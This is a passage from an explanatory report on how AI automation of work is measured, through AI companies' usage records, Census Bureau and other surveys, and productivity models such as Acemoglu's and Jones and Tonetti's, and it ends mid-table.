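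The June release also improved the index by replacing one-week samples with continuous sampling and adding a classifier for what each conversation produces, such as a report or an app. But its main text doesn't include a new automation share for the API, and in mid-November Anthropic's public dashboard still showed June 26 as the date of its last update.

### How observed exposure works

Anthropic uses the same labels to build observed exposure, which Massenkoff and McCrory introduced in *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026). The score for a task is

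**score = U × F × (0.5 + 0.5a)**

U is 1 if Claude's work-related use for the task passes a minimum, and 0 otherwise. F is a feasibility filter, which is 0 for tasks in class E0 of the 2023 exposure ratings and 1 for the rest. The last term is the automation weight, in which a is the share of the task's use that counts as automation. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the estimated time each takes.

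In the billing complaints example, suppose that use of Claude passes the minimum, the 2023 raters considered the task feasible, and 70 percent of the use is automated. The task then scores 1 × 1 × (0.5 + 0.35) = 0.85. If settling these complaints fills a fifth of a representative's week, it adds 0.17 to the occupation's score.

| Case | Task score |
|---|---|
| 70 percent of use is automated | 0.85 |
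| All use is automated | 1.00 |
| All use is augmentation | 0.50 |
| Use is just below the minimum | 0 |
| The 2023 raters put the task in E0 | 0 |

A task's score jumps from 0 to at least 0.5 once usage reaches the minimum, and further growth in usage adds nothing. A task for which one worker in a hundred uses Claude can score the same as a task for which nearly everyone does. So observed exposure comes closer to counting the tasks Claude is used for than to measuring how much of each task it does. The problem with the labels also affects the score. If a task's automated share dropped from 75 to 50 percent only because Anthropic had begun counting smaller calls, its score would drop from 0.875 to 0.75.

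The feasibility filter makes the measure partly circular. Even if thousands of businesses gave Claude a task that the 2023 raters had put in E0, the task would still score zero, so observed exposure cannot be used to find where those raters were too pessimistic. The gap between observed and theoretical exposure also means little, because the formula limits observed exposure to tasks that passed the theoretical test. When researchers fit new ratings to observed exposure, as Mouchel and colleagues did with their calibrated index, the 2023 judgments influence the new ratings too.

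The filter keeps the index from counting manual work that AI cannot do. If someone asks Claude how to repair a boiler, for example, the conversation may match the task of repairing boilers, even though Claude has only given advice. A better filter would use current ratings, and Anthropic could publish the scores with and without it.

A task can score zero because nobody used Claude for it, too few people did, or the filter removed it, so people use Claude for more than the 7.6 percent of tasks that score above zero. According to Anthropic's March report, about 49 percent of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude. A task counts toward that figure if it has appeared in any sample so far.

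In the June release, Anthropic linked usage data to survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users. The users' estimates of the share of their work AI could do entirely on its own were higher than the observed exposure scores for their occupations. Across occupations, the estimates still rose with the observed scores. The respondents are far from typical of US workers. About 30 percent have computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US employees, and only 12 percent are women.

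### OpenAI's and Microsoft's records

ChatGPT has many more users than Claude, and its usage records differ from Claude's. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), a team of OpenAI staff and academic economists, studied messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in mid-2024 to 73 percent a year later. Writing was the most common use at work, accounting for about 40 percent of work messages. In about two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they supplied, for example by editing or translating it.

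Only 4.2 percent of the ChatGPT messages concerned programming. Even if all of them were for work, programming would make up about 16 percent of work messages. On Claude.ai, computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 36 percent of all conversations in August 2025, including personal ones. Each company has records only of its own customers, so a national estimate based on Claude's records would make programming look more important, and one based on ChatGPT's would make writing look more important.

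*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 200,000 conversations from 2024 between US users and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It separated what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. When someone asks how to print a document, for example, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI is doing the work of a trainer. In 40 percent of conversations, the user's activities and the AI's did not overlap at all.

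An index that gives each conversation one task has to choose whose job the conversation counts toward. A question about printing could count toward the exposure of the office worker who prints or of the technician who used to explain the printer, and those jobs have different risks. Microsoft's team calculated results for both. They combined how often an activity appeared with how well the AI completed it and how much of it the AI could handle. Interpreters and translators came out near the top.

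The three companies agree that people mainly use these systems to write, to find information and to have things explained. In Anthropic's June data, the most common products of a conversation were explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent), which is close to what OpenAI found. Physical work hardly appears in any of the studies. However, all three used language models to sort the conversations and O\*NET to describe the work, so they could share some of the same mistakes. The companies agree much less about amounts, such as what share of use is for work.

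### Missing users and unequal conversations

Even Anthropic's data on the use of its own product is incomplete. Massenkoff, Lyubich and colleagues (2026) explain in their March report that the API sample leaves out customers who reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The Claude.ai sample for November 2025 came from the Free, Pro and Max plans, so it missed people who use Claude through a company-wide subscription. The use of open-weight models is even harder to observe. A bank that runs one on its own computers can automate thousands of tasks without sending a record to any AI company.

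The index also counts each conversation once, whether it asks for a haiku or a working app. In November 2025, Claude estimated that the average chat on Claude.ai covered work that would take a person 3.1 hours alone, compared with 1.7 hours for an API record. It judged 67 percent of the chats and 49 percent of the API records successful. If success is equally common in automated and other use, about 37 percent of API records were both automated and successful, half the headline figure. The 37 percent may be too low, because Claude judged single exchanges and some of them belonged to longer jobs that eventually succeeded.

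Wages are one way to weight the conversations. Anthropic assigns each task the average hourly wage of the workers who do it, and on this measure the average for Claude.ai conversations fell from $49.30 to $47.90 by February 2026. Hourly wages don't measure how many hours were saved, so estimated hours would be a better weight if the estimates are sound. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers, but most other occupations have no such check.

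Changes in who uses Claude, and when, can look like changes in the economy. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of Claude.ai conversations between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on their winter break. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements also brought in many first-time users during the February sample week. In the continuous data, personal use rises from around 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common in mid-April as on an average day in May. Continuous sampling makes it possible to account for these weekly and seasonal patterns, but it cannot correct for a new product or a different mix of customers.

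The AI companies that publish these figures want customers to believe that their systems can do valuable work, and they have reasons to avoid alarming workers and regulators. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said in September 2026 that his team was exploring whether the company could steer its technology toward augmenting workers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). If Anthropic pursues this reasonable aim, the augmentation share becomes a measure of its own success, and Anthropic also designs the product, writes the classifier and decides what to release. The published numbers are not necessarily slanted, and Anthropic releases the data behind its reports, including results that could worry workers. But outsiders get the data only after Claude has labeled the conversations, so they cannot relabel them.

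The main advantage of usage records is that they show actual tasks sooner than any other source. The share of Claude.ai conversations that involved searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03 to 0.49 percent within months of Claude gaining web search in March 2025. Employment statistics would take far longer to show any change, and they record occupations, not tasks. Usage records are therefore valuable for spotting new uses, such as the growth in automated sales outreach. They are much less useful for estimating what share of all sales work AI has taken over, because that calculation also requires the hours people spend on sales without AI.

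### Opening the records to outsiders

In spring 2026, Anthropic let the Stanford lab, a lab at the University of Oxford, and METR design their own studies of its usage data. Each group used Anthropic Insights to analyze roughly 250,000 conversations and received only grouped results. Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and material that might help people break its usage rules. It had no other say over what the groups published.

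The pilot was slow and expensive, and it showed that results depend heavily on how a question is worded. Anthropic's own staff refine their questions over weeks, but the outside groups could not, because every new set of results needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations that they could read directly. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on the Claude data. Anthropic currently decides who gets access and is considering whether to expand the program.

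Governments could instead require AI companies to give researchers access to usage records. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers data for studying certain risks to society. A similar rule for AI companies would let researchers study questions that a company might prefer to avoid. The rule alone would not produce a regular statistic, because each team would define automation in its own way.

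Mandatory reporting by AI companies would make usage records more useful for measuring automation. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed in 2025 that large employers report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor, but their bill doesn't cover AI companies' usage records. A statistical office could ask each large AI company for a quarterly table of total use by task, with separate figures for business use, personal use and coding agents. The office would also need to supply the classifier that sorts conversations by task, or at least a fixed set of test conversations for every company to label, so that a new model or product wasn't mistaken for a change in the economy.

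Companies would object to the cost and to revealing their sales, although statistical offices already collect confidential business data under laws that forbid them to publish figures for a single firm. Coverage is a harder problem, because a more burdensome reporting rule for commercial AI services would give some businesses more reason to run open-weight models themselves. A statistical office would have to ask those businesses directly about such uses.

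## Surveys of firms and workers

Surveys can reach businesses that run their own AI models, as well as those that don't use AI at all, but their results differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites three separate surveys, which found that at the end of 2025 about 18 percent of US firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78 percent of workers were at firms that used AI in some form. These figures could all be right because they measure different things, but none of them counts tasks.

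### The Census Bureau's survey

The main official source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the US Census Bureau has asked about AI since September 2023. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and splits them into six panels of about 200,000, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025). It surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the form every twelve weeks for a year. The sample covers employers outside farming and leaves out self-employed people without staff.

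The AI question has always covered a business's use of AI "in the last two weeks", but the rest of its wording has changed twice, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

| Collection period | Name of the technology | Use that counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to autumn 2025 | "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" | "in producing goods or services" |
| November 17, 2025 to October 18, 2026 | "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" | "in any of its business functions" |
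| From October 19, 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" | "in any of its business functions" |

In the last survey before the change to "SI", covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, 24.6 percent of businesses reported using AI. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows a rate of 17.3 percent in early November 2025. Large firms use AI the most. Willison's averages of six successive surveys are 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21 and 24 percent for each size group below 50 employees.

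Only about one business in ten replies to the survey, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a study of its AI questions. The Bureau adjusts for nonresponse but cannot know whether the businesses that didn't reply use AI. If they use it five percentage points less often than similar businesses that replied, the published rate is 4.5 points too high.

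Firms' reported use of AI is at least consistent with their earlier expectations. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent reported using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to the trade site TechInformed.

### Two changes of wording

The first change raised the adoption rate from about 10 percent to 17 percent almost at once. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to firms that use AI in marketing, administration or finance, which the old question left out.

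The old wording asked about the production of goods and services to screen out incidental use, such as reading an AI answer in a search engine. *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this reason in its summary of a January 2025 meeting, where a committee of the American Economic Association (AEA) brought together 40 economists and other experts to discuss how to measure AI's effects. But the old wording could also miss automated customer service or hiring. The new wording includes those uses, but it also includes incidental ones, such as a restaurant owner once asking a chatbot for a slogan.

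No single correction factor can join the two series, because the ratio between them varies by industry. Allen's figures imply that reported use rose from about 5 to 12 percent in manufacturing and from about 23 to 33 percent in professional services. Professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one.

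In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Bureau's data in which AI use by the largest firms appeared to be falling. The Bureau replaced the question two months later, so nobody can tell whether the fall would have continued.

The second change was unrelated to measurement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* The Bureau now explains on its form that "SI" is what it used to call AI, and gives new examples of use, including marketing, coding and customer service.

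The new wording could move the rate in either direction. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A dentist whose website has a booking chatbot may not think she uses superintelligence. Other firms may see the longer list of examples and remember uses they would have forgotten. These effects could cancel out, so a steady rate would not prove that the new wording made no difference. The Bureau could test this by giving each version to a random half of a panel for a few rounds, if the order allows it.

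Including examples in a survey question can greatly change how many firms report using AI. European firms answer separate questions about AI in production and AI for any purpose. St. Louis Fed economists used the ratio between the two sets of answers to predict that about 34 percent of US firms would report using AI for any purpose, twice the share found with the reworded US question. One likely reason is that the European form lists eight specific technologies, and a firm may recognize one it wouldn't have thought of as AI.

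### Why estimates range from 18 to 78 percent

The 78 percent figure comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to executives, 1,032 of whom answered its questions about AI in November 2025. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, June 2026) gives the result as a share of US firms, but Allen makes clear that it is weighted by employment, so a firm with 1,000 employees counts a hundred times as much as a firm with ten.

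Weighting matters because jobs are concentrated in a few large firms. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of US firms but have 27 percent of the jobs. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 percent of firms and have 56 percent of the jobs.

Allen thinks the most likely main cause of the gap is differences in sampling and in the unit counted. Later Census figures suggest that weighting by employment explains less than a quarter of it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, this weighting raises the 18 percent to 32 percent, which closes 14 of the 60 points.

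The broad definition of AI accounts for a further 24 points. The Atlanta Fed asked about seven kinds of technology, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. Only 54 percent of workers were at firms that used large language models to generate text.

That leaves a gap of 22 points, between 32 and 54 percent, unexplained. The gap may be larger, since the Bureau's question covers more than language models.

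Survey results may depend partly on who fills in the form. In late 2025, 10 to 11 percent of the Bureau's respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) combine the Atlanta Fed's survey with similar ones in three other countries and argue that executives are in the best position to know.

Goldschlag is not convinced that respondents' roles explain the gap. Bonney and colleagues compared replies to the Bureau from owners, executives and administrative staff, and found differences too small to account for much of it. Allen points out that executives may also feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI.

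Respondents may also disagree about whether an employee's use of AI counts as the firm's. In the Bureau's data, employees used AI for work tasks at 23 percent of firms, but only 18 percent of firms reported using AI in a business function. Some respondents evidently don't count a chatbot that an employee uses to write emails.

### Use, hours and time saved by workers

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey 5,000 to 6,000 people each quarter about generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey. The share of workers who report using it varies widely with the period and frequency specified in the question. In November 2025, 40.7 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their job, 35.2 percent said they had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12 percent said they had used it daily.

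Other surveys give similar results when the questions match. Jonathan Hartley and colleagues found that 36 percent of workers used generative AI in December 2025, and Allen reports that a third of those users used it daily, which also comes to about 12 percent of workers. The Pew Research Center's figure for 2025 was only 21 percent, but Pew asked how much of people's work is "done with AI", and someone who uses a chatbot occasionally could reasonably answer "none".

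Counting the hours people work with AI is more informative than counting its users. As described earlier, generative AI was involved in 5.7 percent of US work hours in mid-2025. Bick and colleagues also estimated that in late 2024 it saved time equivalent to 1.4 percent of work hours, or about 34 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. The savings are probably larger now because AI systems have improved and more people use them.

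Time saved measures automation more closely than the number of users does, but it includes time saved through augmentation and depends on workers' guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI.

More seriously, worker surveys miss tasks that no longer involve a worker. If software takes over billing complaints completely, the customer service representatives who used to settle them have no AI use to report for that task, and any who lost their jobs to the software have no job to report on. If AI moves from helping people to replacing them, the share of workers who use it could fall while the share of work that is automated rises.

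### One adopter among ten firms

Suppose an economy has ten firms and 1,000 employees. One firm has 550 employees and uses AI, while the other nine have 50 each and don't. The adoption rate is 10 percent if each firm counts equally and 55 percent if firms are weighted by employment.

Now suppose that 200 people at the large firm each use AI for four hours of a 40-hour week. AI also fully handles tasks that used to take employees 200 hours a week, and those employees now do other work.

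| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 1 of 10 | 10 percent |
| Employees at firms that use AI | 550 of 1,000 | 55 percent |
| Employees who use AI | 200 of 1,000 | 20 percent |
| Work hours that involve AI | 800 of 40,000 | 2 percent |
| Hours of work that AI has taken over | 200 of 40,000 | 0.5 percent |

If a manager at one of the small firms then uses a chatbot once to write a job advertisement, the adoption rate by firms doubles to 20 percent. The rate by employment rises to 60 percent, but the automated share stays at 0.5 percent.

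If the large firm automates half of its work, however, the automated share rises to 27.5 percent while both adoption rates stay the same, because the firm was already using AI. Adoption rates change most when firms first try AI, and they provide little information about what firms do with it afterward.

### Measuring how much firms use AI

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Bureau added supplementary questions, including whether firms used AI in any of fifteen business functions. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms using AI did so in three functions or fewer, and that sales and marketing was the most common function. Firms that used AI in more functions were also more likely to report that it had reduced their employment, so asking how broadly a firm uses AI seems to provide information that asking only whether it uses AI does not.

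The supplement's best question for measuring automation is whether AI performed a task "previously done by an employee". According to Goldschlag, 10 percent of AI-using firms said it had. Of those, 71 percent said it had replaced only "a small number" of tasks. If 18 percent of firms use AI, about 1.8 percent of all firms had used it to replace any tasks, and about 0.5 percent had replaced more than a small number.

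This measure is much closer to automation than the headline adoption rate, but it still counts firms instead of tasks or hours. "A small number" of tasks could be a large part of the work at a firm that does only a few things. The supplement also includes a question on whether AI took over operations from existing software or equipment, which could help separate new automation from the replacement of older technology.

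Spending is another measure of intensity. More than half of the businesses that use Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, were paying for AI by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That is about twice the Bureau's rate for the same month, but Goldschlag warns that Ramp's data do not represent all US businesses.

Bank records give a much lower figure for new small firms. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* shows that 6.5 percent of small firms that started in 2025 paid for an AI tool in their first month, up from 1.6 percent of those that started in 2023.

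A count of firms that pay for AI gives a $20 subscription the same weight as a million-dollar contract. The Census Bureau plans to collect dollar amounts by including a question on AI expenses in the 2025 edition of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. The results will be slow to arrive, since the newest data available in mid-2026 were for 2023. Falling prices will also distort them, as they did the figures for computers.

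*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), a survey by Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, covers how often a firm uses AI, how much it spends on it and what percentage of its staff use it.

### Proposals to reform US surveys

Participants in the AEA session expected yes-or-no questions about AI use to lose most of their value, because nearly every business may soon use software with some AI in it. The same thing happened with the internet. By the end of 2000, 89 percent of US businesses with at least 100 employees used it for basic purposes such as email, but only 13 percent used it for more advanced ones such as selling online.

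The session's summary suggests asking whether a firm built its own AI, hired specialists to build it, or bought products that contain it. It also recommends plain terms that will stay in use, so the change to "SI" looks especially unhelpful. The three categories would separate a bank that designs its own systems from a café whose accounting program has a new AI feature, but they would not show how much work AI does in either.

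Goldschlag makes eleven proposals, most of which extend existing surveys and records. The Census Bureau would ask about AI every year in its Annual Business Survey, which covers at least 300,000 businesses but has included AI questions only in some years. It would also run the AI supplement more often. The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of more than 65,000 households, would add questions about AI at work.

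Other proposals would connect data that agencies and companies now hold separately. For example, the Bureau could link firms' answers about AI to payroll records and compare hiring at firms that use AI with hiring at firms that don't. AI companies could share information about their business customers so the Bureau could check survey answers against purchases.

The Census Bureau has run its AI supplement twice since late 2023 and has proposed making some AI questions part of the regular survey, according to *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey*.

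These reforms would improve estimates of adoption rates, but calculating an automated share requires data on hours. The household survey could ask workers how long they spend on their main tasks and how much of each AI does. Because workers cannot report on tasks they no longer have, the Bureau would also need to ask firms how many hours a week employees used to spend on the tasks AI has taken over. The annual survey is the better place for that question, since a longer form every twelve weeks could reduce an already very low response rate.

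Goldschlag warns that the longer a firm has used AI, the less able it is to separate AI's effects from those of its other changes. Statistical agencies should therefore start recording soon how long people spend on each task, while people still do most of these tasks. They won't be able to collect this information reliably after the work is automated.

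## Productivity statistics and what they reveal about automation

Statistical offices rarely record how long people spend on a task, but they track how much an economy produces and how many hours its people work. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, while total factor productivity (TFP) also accounts for the machines and software people use. If AI does a task more cheaply than a person did, TFP should rise.

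Some economists estimate how many tasks AI will affect and calculate how much total factor productivity (TFP) should grow as a result. Jones and Tonetti do the reverse, using seventy years of TFP data to estimate the effect of automation.

### From affected tasks to TFP

The best-known forward calculation comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It uses Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result about how savings in one part of an economy add up. For small changes, total productivity rises by the saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP. If tasks that make up 5 percent of GDP become 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 1 percent more with the same resources. Acemoglu's version has four inputs:

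**TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth doing with AI × labor cost saving × labor share**

The formula includes the labor share because AI saves labor costs, which are only part of an exposed task's cost. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) keeps this formula and Acemoglu's labor share but changes the other three inputs, and its result is almost ten times as large.

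| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9 percent | 60 percent |
| Exposed tasks worth doing with AI | 23 percent | 50 percent |
| Labor cost saving | 27 percent | 40 percent |
| Labor share, adjusted for exposure | 57 percent | 57 percent |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7 percent | 6.8 percent |
| Added to TFP growth each year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

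In an April 2024 draft, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, according to a quotation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He then lowered the estimate to less than 0.55 percent because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, whereas success in harder tasks depends on context and is difficult to measure.

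Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the share of tasks affected. Multiplying the first two inputs gives 4.6 percent of tasks for Acemoglu and 30 percent for Aghion and Bunel, more than six times as many. Their figures for cost savings differ by a factor of only 1.5.

Acemoglu took the 19.9 percent from the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The 60 percent comes from an index based on workers' abilities, and Aghion and Bunel assume the exposed share of GDP is about the same. The next input has a firmer but narrow basis. A study of computer vision found that, at the costs of the time, US firms would profit from using AI for 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies that figure to the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the figure to about 50 percent by the end of the decade. Their assumption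 looks more realistic because AI has become much cheaper since 2024, but nobody has shown that vision tasks are a good guide to office work.

The estimated savings depend on which experiments are averaged. Acemoglu's 27 percent matches the average of a 14 percent gain among customer support agents and a 40 percent gain in a writing experiment. Aghion and Bunel use about 25 percent for the support agents, whose gains grew over the first few months, and add a study of programmers that found a 55.8 percent gain. The formula gives 0.07 percentage points a year with the lowest value they consider plausible for each input, and 1.24 with the highest.

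Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect on productivity growth from earlier technology booms instead of from tasks. Labor productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year as electricity spread in the 1920s, and US growth rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent a year in the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. An AI boom of similar size would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. But this estimate holds only if AI matters as much as computers or electricity did, which is most of what people disagree about.

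### Larger savings per task

Changing only the assumed savings can also produce very large estimates. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reruns the calculation with a productivity effect of 175.1 percent, projected from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. Multiplying this by the 19.9 percent of tasks and the 57 percent labor share gives nearly 20 percent over ten years.

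Two choices inflate this result. The calculation leaves out the share of tasks worth doing with AI, which alone makes the answer more than four times as large as it would be with Acemoglu's 23 percent. It also treats a 175 percent rise in productivity as a 175 percent cost saving, though no saving can exceed 100 percent. A worker with that rise does 2.75 times as much per hour, which cuts the labor cost of each unit by 64 percent. With 64 percent in the formula, the gain is about 7 percent. The confusion matters much less for small effects, since a 27 percent rise in productivity is a 21 percent saving.

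Anthropic used records of how people use Claude, instead of exposure ratings, to decide which tasks AI affects. For its original study, it had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each piece of work would take with and without AI. The average time saving was about 80 percent. Anthropic weighted the tasks by wages and by the time workers spend on them, and assumed no saving for tasks it hadn't observed. Assuming the whole economy takes ten years to adopt AI of the current quality, it estimated that labor productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster, which corresponds to about 1.1 points of total factor productivity (TFP) growth.

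Anthropic measures each gain as a logarithm, so an 80 percent time saving counts as 1.61, about six times Acemoglu's 0.27. To produce the 1.8 points, the affected tasks must make up roughly 11 percent of the wage bill. Anthropic's estimate therefore involves far fewer affected tasks than Aghion and Bunel's, but a much larger gain on each. Claude's time estimates leave out work done outside the conversation, such as checking the answer. Anthropic notes that randomized trials usually found smaller time savings, between 14 and 56 percent, and that in one application people took longer with AI.

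In January 2026, Anthropic revised the estimate to account for two of these problems. It multiplied each task's saving by Claude's success rate, then adjusted for bottlenecks, which are tasks that AI doesn't speed up and that hold back the rest of a job. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as many hours in the classroom.

| Adjustment | Based on Claude.ai | Based on the API |
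|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Success rates | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Success rates and bottlenecks | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

*Points added to annual growth in US labor productivity, from Anthropic.*

Adjusted for success rates, the figures amount to 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points of TFP growth, almost the same as Aghion and Bunel's estimate. The two estimates use very different inputs, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

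How often a task must appear before it counts affects the estimate more than either adjustment. Anthropic had to set this threshold for its larger sample of a million conversations. According to a footnote in the January report, it chose 200 conversations because that reproduced the earlier 1.8 points. Counting every task that appeared in at least 15 would have given an estimate of about 5 points a year. Tasks that are rare in Claude's use make up a lot of people's work, and the method assumes that AI will eventually speed up every instance of a task it counts.

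None of these formulas can be used to calculate the automated share from productivity growth. Suppose AI raises TFP by 1 percent over ten years and the labor share is 57 percent. AI could have produced that gain by saving a tenth of the labor cost on 17.5 percent of tasks, or half the labor cost on 3.5 percent of tasks. The formula also treats automation and augmentation alike, because it counts only the labor cost saved.

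### The model behind the historical estimate

Jones and Tonetti try to find out how much automation has contributed to past growth. In their model, an economy produces output Y from a fixed set of tasks:

**Y = Z × ( ∫ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di )^(σ/(σ−1))**

**Yᵢ = mᵢKᵢ + hᵢLᵢ**

The first line combines the output of every task, Yᵢ, weighted by the task's importance, αᵢ. Z is everything else that affects productivity, such as better products or resources going to the wrong firms. In the second line, either capital (K) or labor (L) can do each task. A unit of capital does mᵢ of the task, and a unit of labor does hᵢ. A firm gives the task to a machine once the ratio of the machine's productivity to a worker's is at least as high as the ratio of the machine's price to the wage.

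The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. Any value below 1 makes tasks "weak links", so the scarcest task limits total output however abundant the others become. For example, Jones notes that desktop computers give people 100 million times as many transistors as they had access to in the 1970s. People's productivity hasn't risen by the same factor, because they still have to decide what to compute.

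With weak links, extensive automation can have a modest effect on output. Suppose machines took over tasks that account for a third of GDP and became infinitely productive at them. GDP would rise by less than a fifth if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, and by half if σ is 0.5. An economist looking only at GDP could easily underestimate how much work machines had taken over.

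### Why automation contributes both nothing and 87 percent

Jones and Tonetti divide TFP growth into four parts:

**TFP growth = gZ + sK × gm + sL × gh + switching effect**

Here gZ is the growth of Z, gm is the average growth in machines' productivity at the tasks they do, and gh is the average growth in people's productivity at theirs. The weights sK and sL are capital's and labor's shares of income. The switching effect is the economy's gain at the moment tasks move from people to machines. It is proportional to the cost of doing those tasks with labor minus the cost of doing them with capital.

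If machines improve gradually, that difference is zero. Suppose it costs $10 for a customer service representative to settle a billing complaint, and the cost of using software falls steadily from $15. The firm switches when the software reaches $10, so it saves nothing at first. By the time the cost has fallen to $5, the firm saves $5 on every complaint, but the formula counts all of that saving as better machines (gm) and none of it as a gain from the switch.

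Automation's importance looks very different when we ask what would have happened without it. If the firm had never switched, it would still be paying $10 and would have gained nothing from better software. Jones and Tonetti make this comparison for all US private business. They keep the set of automated tasks fixed as of 1950, let machines and people improve at their actual rates, and find that at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

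Rearranging the formula shows where the 87 percent comes from:

**TFP growth = (gZ + gh) + sK × (gm − gh)**

Jones and Tonetti split the 1.2 percent annual growth in total factor productivity into two parts. One part comes from machines improving faster than people. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster, and multiplying that by capital's average income share of 35 percent gives at least about 1.3 points of growth. The other part, which doesn't depend on machines outpacing people, was no more than −0.1 percent a year.

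When σ is below 1, capital's share shrinks as machines get better at a fixed list of tasks, because those tasks become so cheap that they make up very little of total costs. In the frozen economy, where machines get no new tasks, capital's share falls to almost nothing by 2023, compared with the actual 42 percent. Further improvements in those machines then add almost nothing to TFP. In the real economy, firms kept giving machines new tasks, so the improvements continued to raise TFP.

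The two answers measure automation over different periods, one at the moment a task is automated and the other over the decades that follow. This makes it hard to infer the automated share from annual TFP figures. TFP growth in 2026 includes gains from payroll software that replaced clerks long ago, but may not yet include any from tasks that AI has just taken over.

The finding of zero gain also depends on AI improving gradually. If earlier language models couldn't do a task at all, and a new one can do it on release for a hundredth of what people charge, switching to it would produce a large gain at once. How soon TFP responds therefore depends partly on whether AI automates tasks gradually or in jumps, which the economic model doesn't determine.

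### Where the automated share came from

Jones and Tonetti could not get the automated share, β, from the national accounts. The accounts provide output, capital, labor and income shares, from which they calculate that the productivity of labor as a whole grew by 2.3 percent a year. Some of this growth came from Z and from people getting better at their tasks. The rest came from automation itself, which concentrates workers on fewer tasks and so raises the amount of labor on each. If x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and all workers are equally productive at every task, then

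**2.3 percent = gZ + gh + x ÷ (1 − σ)**

The national accounts supply only the left side of the equation. If x is 1.7 percent and σ is 0.3, automation contributes 2.4 points and everything else contributes −0.1. If x is half that and σ is unchanged, automation contributes 1.2 points and everything else 1.1. Both splits total 2.3 points, so the national accounts are equally consistent with either.

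The 1.7 percent comes from the task lists and labels that Jones and Tonetti got from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, with every task weighted equally. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each sector, but decided it would take too long and the assistants would find it hard to apply the same standards.

Their published prompts have some problems. The instructions for motor vehicles tell ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, wording apparently left over from the agriculture version. They also tell it not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanized, which is reasonable for a historical list but could raise the measured rate of automation. Finally, they exclude tasks that didn't exist in 1950.

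Jones and Tonetti tested their results by changing σ and by halving the automation rate.

| Assumption | Machines' lead over people, at least | TFP growth lost by freezing automation, at least |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 points a year | 57 percent |
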